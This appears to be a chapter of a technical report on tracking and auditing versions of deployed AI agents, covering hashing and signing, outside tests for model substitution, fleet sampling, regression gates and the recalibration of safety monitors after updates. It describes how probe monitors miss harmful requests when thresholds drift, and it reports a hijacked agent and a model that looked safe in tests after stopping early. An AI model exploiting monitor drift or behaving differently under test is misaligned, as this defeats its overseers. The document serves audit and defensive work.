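A useful version record has an identifier for every part that can change what the agent does, and the time when the copy started using it. For a file or a prompt, the identifier can be a hash. The record for this conversation might look like this:

| Part | Identifier | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Requested "assistant-latest", provider reported "assistant-september" | 14 September, 10:00 |
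| System prompt | Hash 7c1e… (release 42) | 15 September, 09:00 |
| Harness | Hash 3fa9… | 2 September, 11:20 |
| Tools | Order lookup 5.2, refunds 3.0, email 1.8 | 9 September, 16:45 |
| Settings and permissions | Hash e61a…, refunds up to €200 | 2 September, 11:20 |
| Memory | Snapshot 88214, with notes 5130 and 6022 in the prompt | 15 September, 14:05 |
| Experiment group | "Shorter answers", group B | 7 September, 08:00 |
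| Provider's server and chip type | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The investigator now has two likely causes, because the model changed on Monday and the prompt on Tuesday morning. Comparing the saved prompts of releases 41 and 42 would show the change from 30 days to 90. The last line could matter in a case like Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, when some servers gave worse answers than others under the same model name.

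The times should come from the copy itself. A copy that reads its prompt only when it starts, and last started at 08:50, will still have the old prompt at 14:05 even though the operator installed the new one at 09:00. The harness can avoid recording the wrong version by hashing the prompt it actually sends to the model.

Researchers already keep records like this for experiments. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that saves the full context before each model call, every tool definition, and both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. The run records in *PACE* (2026) include the revisions of the harness and the model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents helping to control industrial plants have the model identifier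 logged with every decision, because a cloud model may change without notice.

The memory line needs the most detail. An agent may have thousands of notes but put only two in the prompt, and *Memorix* (2026) points out that a version history of each memory file doesn't show which notes the agent received. Even one note can change an agent's answers. In Hagar's experiment, six models answered the same election questions using the same ten search results for each question. Adding one sentence to memory saying that the user liked a certain publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Without the memory line, the two versions of the agent would have had identical records.

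### Five kinds of evidence

The investigator also needs to know how far to trust each identifier. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported label | Somebody gave the copy this name | Whoever supplied the label | Almost nothing |
| Deployment log | The operator recorded this installation | The operator | Storage and protection against editing |
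| Signed files | The files match those the signer released | The signer, and whoever checks the files | Hashing every file |
| Public log of builds | The signer released this build openly | The log's operator and the people who watch it | Little per release, but releases become public |
| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded software with this hash | The chip maker | Special hardware and a list of expected hashes |

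**Labels.** Asking a model what it is doesn't work. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute model tested claimed to be the model it had replaced. The name in an API response is better evidence if it comes directly from the model's maker, but a reseller can forge it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the resellers it audited. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 24 resold endpoints (each is one model at one provider's address) in which 45.8% failed. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 were running the small model GLM-4-9B.

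A deployment log is more useful if it records the hash of its installed software that each copy reports after installation, as cars do in Uptane's manifest, rather than what the operator meant to install. The log also needs protection, because an altered entry can look just like a genuine one (*NovaFabric*, 2026). A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain to hide a change, so it should regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the company.

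The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file, including weights and configuration, and signs the list. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, the project's lead described plans to sign agents' instruction files as well.

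A signature only detects changes to the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that many organisations sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature.

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores the weights in fewer bits and is often made by somebody other than the model's maker. The maker's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the new file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such files, and none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild a file and compare it with the published one. The main obstacle seems to be poor records, since supplying two missing details in a trial on four collections made it possible to rebuild seven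 of eight files exactly.

Checking a signature can add very little time if the software hashes the model while downloading it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing in a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. At 1 GB per second, a separate pass over a 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore proposes hashing on the graphics chips that run the model. Kliukovkin points out that another program on the same machine could still change the files after a successful check.

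**Public logs.** Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system that records each signature in a log anyone can read. A rogue employee could still sign a model in the company's name, but the company could see the entry. Google (2025) makes a similar point about signatures on malicious files. If copies refuse any build that isn't in the log, a provider also can't secretly send one customer a special version. A copy can check this without downloading the whole log. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes. The log shows which builds exist, but the investigator still has to find out which one was running at 14:05.

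**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. In outline, this works as follows:

1. When the machine starts, protected hardware hashes the software before it runs.
2. The person checking the machine sends it a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
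4. The checker verifies the signature and looks for the hash in a list of released builds.

This is the only one of the five methods that ties a build to a particular machine without relying on the operator's word, but it covers only what the hardware hashed. If the agent fetches its prompt from a database after starting, the measured software has to hash the prompt and add it to the statement. The statement also describes a machine, so it doesn't by itself show a customer which version wrote an email they received. According to an internet draft by Sharif, no system in commercial use signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version.

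A mathematical proof that a certain model produced a certain answer would remove the need to trust the chip maker. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a customer-service agent.

### Agent identifiers

Someone who deals with another company's agent has no access to that company's deployment log. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, an ID. The ID would link a unique identifier to attributes that can include the system prompt, the agent's memory and earlier incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to its maintenance history.

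Version data is optional in this proposal. An ID could refer to one dated version of GPT-4 or to all versions of it. A footnote suggests an identifier for an instance between two points in time, which is what the investigator needs for 14:05. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) is more specific and includes a hash of the model's parameters, the software version and the date of the last update. The hash would identify the weights but not the prompt, which contained release 42's fault.

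An ID also has to belong to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues describe an attack in which someone attaches a genuine ID to a different instance. Digital signatures can make this harder, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or manipulate an agent that has a valid one. If attackers manipulated a trusted company's purchasing agent, it would present the right ID while following their instructions.

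### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer who can't inspect the provider's servers can still compare the model's answers over time, or with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used method. The tester sends the same prompts to both models many times and calculates:

similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

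The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 13, and an answer from the model and one from the API match at 9. The test adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 13 − 2 × 9 = 7. The result would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To check whether 7 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least 7.

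The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that the researchers had quantized or watermarked, using 25 prompts with ten answers each and a 5% false-alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to compare 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1, and 11 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. False alarms alone would explain one or two of these. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, so some of the 11 may have had a harmless software change.

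#### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares the averages from ten requests before a given point with those from ten requests after it.

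In an evaluation on 290 slightly altered models, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 50% for guessing. Collecting one set of samples every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same. Two of the providers the team contacted replied, but neither would give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The method works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, as 23% did in a survey.

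*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by finding prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears.

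The team takes 50 reference samples for each of five such prompts and later takes three more for each. If the tie is still exact, all three later samples for any one prompt will be the same token 25% of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

The method reached about 90% on a similar benchmark, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. It found eight lasting changes while monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

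#### What counts as a change

Some providers add their own system prompt to every request, which changes the wording of the answers even if the weights stay the same. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues added such prompts to unaltered models, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases. Their own test is based on which tool a model picks when several would do equally well, such as three calendars with different names. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and its false alarm rate with added prompts was 7%.

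Which test is better depends on what the customer wants to know. The 67% are false positives if the question is whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, but correct detections if it is whether anything in the agent's release has changed, because a new system prompt is part of a new release.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. Anthropic's routing bug at first sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. If every request were equally likely to be misrouted, a test of 250 requests would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer from a wrong server, but it would get only about two on average. Two odd answers hardly change a comparison of averages, so *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model.

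#### Long conversations

These tests usually take their reference answers from new conversations, which makes them less reliable for agents with a long history. Tian applied Model Equality Testing to nine unaltered models in the middle of long conversations, and it wrongly rejected each of them in 55–100% of trials because the history had changed how they answered. Real substitutions also became harder to detect. When a cheaper model took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet, it picked up Sonnet's style, and a text classifier's detection rate for a DeepSeek substitute fell from 97% to 72%.

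Tian sends the same history to the official model several times and ranks the suspect answer among the replies by how typical it is. With four reference replies, a genuine answer has a one in five chance of being the least typical, and a one in 625 chance of being so four times in a row. In tests on two commercial models, this method detected 81% of substitutions after four turns, with 5.6% false alarms. The 16 reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

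Another approach is to ask a model factual questions at the edge of its knowledge. *KBF* (2026) reports that this method detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and rejected none of the 16 unaltered models. In Tian's smaller version of the test, the false alarm rate with long histories was only 3% under the original decision rule.

None of these tests can show afterwards which version of a model was running at 14:05. A customer who starts testing on Wednesday learns only about the model running on Wednesday. A customer who has collected samples every hour can narrow down when a change happened, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared 24 hours of samples with the next 24, so a change could take most of a day to detect.

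### Hashing the fixed and changing parts separately

Two copies with matching hashes have the same files but can still behave differently. At Anthropic, a compiler bug made some chips drop the most likely word even though the weights were intact. Models with different hashes can also behave almost identically. Liu and Tsai found that changing one compiler setting altered the bytes of a quantized model but worsened a standard measure of how well it predicts text by only 0.06%.

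Hashes become even less informative if they cover memory, because every copy with its own notes then has a unique hash. Comparing two hashes doesn't show whether the copies differ by one note or completely.

It is more useful to hash the parts in groups, according to how often they change:

| Copy | Release | Settings and permissions | Memory | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7c1e | 40bb | 91d0 | e5a2 |
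| B | 7c1e | 40bb | 2f68 | 08c7 |
| C | 7c1e | d913 | 6ae4 | b31f |

The last column shows only that the three copies differ. The other columns show that all three run the same release, that A and B also have the same settings, and that each copy has its own memory. The operator can check the release hash against a signed list and use it to measure version skew. Any change in the settings hash should match an entry in the log that records who changed the settings. The memory hash changes constantly, so it is mainly useful for proving later that nobody has altered a saved snapshot.

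The operator can divide the memory further by hashing each note and then hashing the list of hashes. If copies A and B have 3,000 notes in common and one that differs, comparing their lists identifies that note. However, anyone with access to the hashes who suspects that a note reads "The user is a Republican" can hash that sentence and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by combining each note with a secret key before hashing it.

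The operator also has to keep the prompts and notes themselves, because nobody can reconstruct them from their hashes. This needn't take much space. If the shop's agent works around the clock, it holds 12,000 conversations a day. Saving 80 kB of context for each would take about 1 GB a day, and less if the shop stored the shared system prompt only once.

With the contents saved, the investigator can replay the conversation from 14:05 in either of two ways that *PACE* distinguishes. A replay that uses the model's recorded outputs should match the original in every fixed detail, and can show how the harness turned the model's output into an email and a new return deadline. A live replay calls the model again and may produce different answers. Repeated live replays can show how often the same copy would make the same promise, if the provider still serves the September model.

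## Testing and auditing copies that differ

Replaying a saved conversation tests one copy after something has gone wrong. Auditors look for faults beforehand by giving copies sample tasks and checking what they do. The results apply only to the release, settings and memory those copies had at the time. An auditor who found no fault in the online shop's release 41 still doesn't know whether copies running release 42 give the correct return period.

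*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found that testing one version of a model did not predict how the next or previous version would behave. It also found that a tool's reply of "Task complete" made one model stop early and look safe when it wasn't. An audit report is therefore more useful if it includes a full version record of the tested copies, the exact wording of the tools' replies and the number of times the auditor ran each task.

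### Sampling by version

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 copies of an agent, and 9,500 of them break a certain rule in 0.1% of tasks. The other 500 run a version that breaks it in 5% of tasks. If all the copies do the same number of tasks, those 500 cause about 72% of the fleet's violations.

An auditor has time to check 200 tasks. If the auditor draws them at random from the whole fleet, the average chance of a violation in each task is

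0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

and the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − 0.00345)^200, or about 50%. Only about ten of the 200 tasks come from the faulty version. If the auditor takes 100 tasks from each version, the chance of seeing no violation is 0.999^100 × 0.95^100, or about 0.5%.

| How the auditor picks 200 tasks | Chance of seeing no violation |
|---|---|
| All from one copy, picked at random | 78% |
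| At random from the whole fleet | 50% |
| 100 from each version | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows which version each copy runs. An auditor who relied on Knight Capital's records would have put its outdated eighth server in the wrong group. The figures also assume that the test tasks resemble real work, that each task has the same independent chance of a violation, and that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who notices only half of the violations would miss the fault nearly 8% of the time, even with 100 tasks per version.

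The equal split is good for finding faults but overstates the fleet's violation rate. On average, 2.55% of the 200 tasks would show a violation, compared with 0.345% in real use. To estimate the fleet's rate, the auditor has to weight each version's result by that version's share of the copies.

An auditor who sees no violations in 100 tasks can be 95% confident only that the version's violation rate is below about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for canary groups.

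### When every copy has its own memory

If all 10,000 copies have different notes, each copy is in effect its own version. Running 100 test tasks on each would take a million runs, and the notes would keep changing while the auditor worked. Testing a small random sample of copies is feasible but can easily miss a rare problem. If 20 copies have picked up a bad note, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

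One remedy is to group copies by their history, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations generally became more common as memory grew. Violations also tended to be more common in memory systems that often retrieved summaries instead of the original text. The online shop's auditor could form groups such as new copies, copies that have handled ordinary questions for six months, and copies that have handled many refund disputes, then take several copies from each group, freeze their memories and give them all the same tasks.

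Histories used in testing should come from real use where possible. *Experience Rot* (2026) recommends testing agents on experience they have collected themselves, because a handwritten history can contain procedures that affect the result.

The auditor can also pick extreme cases, such as the copies with the longest memories, the widest permissions or the most complaints. This is a good way to find out how bad the problem can get, but it can't show how common it is.

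Another option is to start with the copies that have changed most. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests converting an agent's memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring its distance from the embedding of a trusted record. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, apply a similar measure to the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts:

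D = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the average embedding of reasoning from approved tests and the average from the agent's latest 100 tasks. D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. An auditor could calculate D for every copy and test the 50 with the highest values first.

In a simulation of 17 agents, this method flagged all seven whose reasoning had shifted and none of the other ten. However, the simulation used randomly generated numbers in place of reasoning, and the shift was large. Real copies would be harder to rank. A copy that has moved from sales to repairs may have a high D and still behave well, while one wrong note about the return period would barely change the average. The auditor should therefore keep part of the sample random.

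Some checks can run on every copy. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the notes an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It could, for example, detect that an assistant in a medical practice had retrieved one patient's records to answer a question from another. The monitor caught 97% of memory-related violations in a medical simulation and 98% in a university simulation. But its scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical simulation and about 60% in the university one were false, so it would be better suited to selecting cases for review than to blocking answers.

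### Tests at each update

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that most tests of agent memory measure it at a single moment and assume the memory system stays the same. In practice, an operator may replace the model behind the memory or move the notes to a new system.

*Experience Rot* shows why testing a fresh copy isn't enough when a service that agents use has changed. Experienced agents failed where new ones succeeded, because they relied on what had worked before and stopped checking. They repeated the old usage 99% of the time when only the documentation described the change, and 69% of the time when the tool's own definition showed it. Labelling each memory with the service's version made little difference. An operator should therefore test a new release with saved memories from real copies as well as with an empty memory.

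A regression test reruns cases that the old version handled to check whether the new version still handles them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 public test questions 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

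| Update | Test | Change in overall score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

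The move to GPT-5.5 raised the overall score on all three tests, but the new model did reliably worse on at least 5% of the questions in each. These shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

Running each question only once would have measured these changes poorly. Across all the comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the 50 runs showed 202 cases where performance on a question got reliably worse. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, a right answer turned into a wrong one in only 87 of these cases. It also did so in 88 other cases where the full set of runs did not confirm a decline.

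The measured decline also depends on what counts as a failure. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

Testing only the cases most likely to get worse would take less work, but nobody has a reliable way to pick them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried several signals, including the new model's confidence, and found that the best one depended on the task and the update.

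An update can also remove a useful behavior that nobody had written down. Gupta and colleagues describe how Nubank's card-delivery agent stopped looking up the customer's details before answering when the bank moved it from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The older model had done this without being told, while the newer one followed its instructions more literally. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 agent then did better than the old one on most of the bank's tests and with customers. Nubank now runs its full set of tests before changing models and keeps separate baseline results for each model.

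#### The judge has versions too

Many operators use an AI model as a judge to score an agent's answers, and an update to the judge can change the scores even if the agent stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how well documents match a search. In one Gemini update, the newer model was more accurate overall but wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly. An operator comparing two releases should therefore use the same version of the judge for both.

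Clear instructions make the choice of judge less important. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. On one test, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version was 0 with a short set of instructions and 0.745 with instructions refined on examples that people had labelled.

Judges can also share the agent's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. They advise checking each judge and model pair against answers known to be correct.

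### Compatibility gates

A compatibility gate blocks an update that fails set tests. The gate should have a separate limit for each kind of task, because a rare but important task has little effect on the total. The online shop might get these results from 1,000 test conversations:

| Task | Conversations | Correct with the old release | Correct with the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 700 | 90% | 95% |
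| Product questions | 250 | 88% | 92% |
| Refunds | 50 | 98% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 89.9% | 93.5% |

A gate based only on the overall score would pass the new release, even though it gets one refund in five wrong. Requiring at least 95% on refunds would block it.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose gates like this for companies that use hosted models. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. It then groups its tests by the risk they address and reviews any update that falls short in any group. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be in the right format, and no code may fail a security test.

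One experiment tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. The prompts asked for login functions, checks on user input, or structured output such as JSON (a standard text format for data). Login and database functions stayed stable across the models, but structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden this pattern.

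Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have changed something on its servers without announcing it, but chance could also explain the result. If the model's code passes that test 80% of the time, there is a 16% chance that it will pass on the first day and fail on the second.

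The trial shows that a small team can find differences this way, but the trial is too small to show how often updates cause them. The researchers used Claude's website, which doesn't show the exact model version or let users hold every setting constant. They chose the prompts by guessing what might go wrong and set the pass marks by intuition. Some comparisons were also between models of different sizes, such as Haiku and Opus, which a customer would expect to differ.

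Three to five runs are also too few for a reliable gate. A prompt that fails one time in five will pass all five runs 33% of the time. But a gate can be too strict. If it requires 40 correct answers out of 40, a version that answers correctly 99% of the time will fail the gate in about a third of attempts. The operator can see whether a gate is too strict by running the old version through it on the same day.

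### Recalibrating monitors

Many operators also use a monitor, a separate program that flags suspicious requests or actions. One type that takes little compute, called a probe, computes a score from the numbers inside the model as it processes a request. The operator chooses a threshold for the score, for instance one that flags 1% of harmless requests. Updating the model changes these numbers, so the same threshold may then flag many more requests or far fewer.

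If a monitor's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average gives a 1% false-alarm rate. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation makes the monitor flag 9.2% of harmless requests at the same threshold. An update that lowers every score by the same amount makes it flag only 0.04%, but it also misses more harmful requests. Neither update changes how the monitor ranks requests, so a test of its ranking would not detect the problem.

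Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this pattern in real models. They kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates of public models and made 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, rising in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The standard measure of ranking, which runs from 0 to 1, never changed by more than 0.0058.

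Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of nine comparisons, most of them between a raw model and a version trained to follow instructions. Such training is a bigger change than most operators make to a working agent. In the second group, mainly updates to models that already followed instructions, three of nine comparisons crossed the limit in one direction or the other. All the models were small, with about 9 billion parameters or fewer.

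An operator that has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold can fix this by running them through the new model and setting the threshold again. This brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons of the first group, without anyone having to label new prompts. To measure how many harmful requests the monitor now catches, the operator also needs known harmful prompts.

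During a staged release, each version needs its own threshold. If 5% of copies had the new model but still used the old threshold, and their false-alarm rate was 15.12%, they would produce 44% of the fleet's false alarms. The threshold also has to change back after a rollback, so it makes sense to store it as part of the agent release.

An operator can test a new monitor before relying on it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco runs new versions of its monitors in "shadow mode". The new version scores requests alongside the old one, but only the old one can block them. Staff compare false alarms, missed attacks and the share of requests that each version flags, then gradually move customers to the new version. Cisco never edits a version after installing it, so customers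 can return to the previous one immediately.

#### Suspending an agent until it passes again

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule for agents in banks. When a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the bank would:

1. suspend the agent immediately;
2. discard the record of approved reasoning that its monitor uses for comparison;
3. repeat the full set of tests, build a new record and calculate a new alarm threshold;
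4. let the agent resume only if it passes.

The two higher-risk classes of agent could not get an exemption. For the highest class, the new record needs at least 500 reasoning samples, and people must review at least 10% of them.

This rule is a reasonable precaution for an agent that can move money, because a monitor with an outdated baseline may give the bank false confidence. It could also be very disruptive, since if 50 agents use the same model, one release from the provider would stop them all on the same day. The rule also depends on the bank finding out about the change. The proposed system checks the provider's API for new versions, so it could miss a change made under the same version name.

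If the provider still serves the old model, the bank can keep the agent on it while testing the new one and avoid most of the downtime. It has to suspend the agent only if the provider has already replaced the old model. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in simulation, so there is no evidence from working banks for the proposal.

### Uniform or varied fleets

Testing is much easier if every copy is the same. An auditor who runs 100,000 tasks on a single version without a violation can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 0.003%. If the same tasks are split equally among 20 versions, the upper limit for each is about 0.06%, which is 20 times higher. This is a strong argument for uniformity, especially when auditors are looking for rare and serious faults that only a very large test can find.

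But if an audit misses a fault in a uniform fleet, the fault can affect every copy at once. Engineers call this the software monoculture problem, after fields planted with a single crop. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed Windows computers at many unrelated organisations because they all used the company's sensor, while computers with other security software kept working.

Monoculture can also make decisions worse overall, because decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof of this by Kleinberg and Raghavan.

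Running several versions doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each version has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables all its copies. A uniform fleet of 10,000 copies loses 100 a year on average, because it has a 1% chance of losing all of them. A fleet with ten independent versions of 1,000 copies each also loses 100 a year on average. It has almost no chance of losing every copy in the same year, but a 9.6% chance of losing at least one version. If the auditor has less time for each version and the risk per version rises to 2%, the average loss doubles.

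The versions also have to be independent, and ten versions of an agent are not independent if they use the same model. If half of the 1% risk comes from the model, the whole fleet still has a 0.5% chance of failing each year.

#### How different are different models?

Begin and colleagues measured how much independent judgement a group of AI agents provides. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent agents is

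N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten copies of one small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because at this correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Pairs of agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised the number from about 1.6 to 2.1. The study used a single set of questions about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than usual.

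Kim and colleagues found correlated errors in a much larger study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company tended to agree more often, as did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

The paper also simulates employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none.

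*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how similarly the models reason. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors because both are measured against the same outcomes.

Variety therefore offers some protection, but less than you would expect from the number of models or companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends checking directly whether models fail together. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of tasks and its monitor misses 10% of mistakes in general tests. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. If the monitor is prone to many of the same mistakes and misses half of the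 agent's, 2.5% of tasks do. An operator can find out which case is closer by testing the monitor on mistakes this agent has made.

The choice also depends on whether simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones. If an agent drafts product descriptions, 1,000 bad drafts in one day are not much worse than 1,000 spread over a year, so the operator can keep one version and test it thoroughly. If a hospital relies on agents to pass on urgent test results, losing all the agents at once could be far more dangerous than losing a few each month. The hospital could run one version every day and keep a second, based on a different model, as a backup. It would then have two versions to audit at every update instead of ten.

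## Who must approve a change to deployed copies

After a new version is tested, someone still has to decide whether to install it. If one person at the company that runs the fleet can push an update without anyone else's approval, that person can change every copy, regardless of the test results. For cars, medical devices and some other products, a public authority may also have to approve the change first.

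### Who can push an update

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that Grok, xAI's chatbot, used to answer posts on X. The new prompt included an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI restored the previous prompt but did not disclose who had made the change. The company had blamed a similar incident in February on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

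xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", the company said in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A review can't stop an employee who is able to install the change without it.

According to IT-Online, xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and announced a 24-hour team to handle bad answers that its automated systems miss. Only the extra checks could block an unauthorised change, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI did not specify what they were. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders criticise it, but doesn't prove that Grok is running the same text. The prompt is also only one part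 of the release. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, and xAI attributed them to an update to code upstream of the bot.

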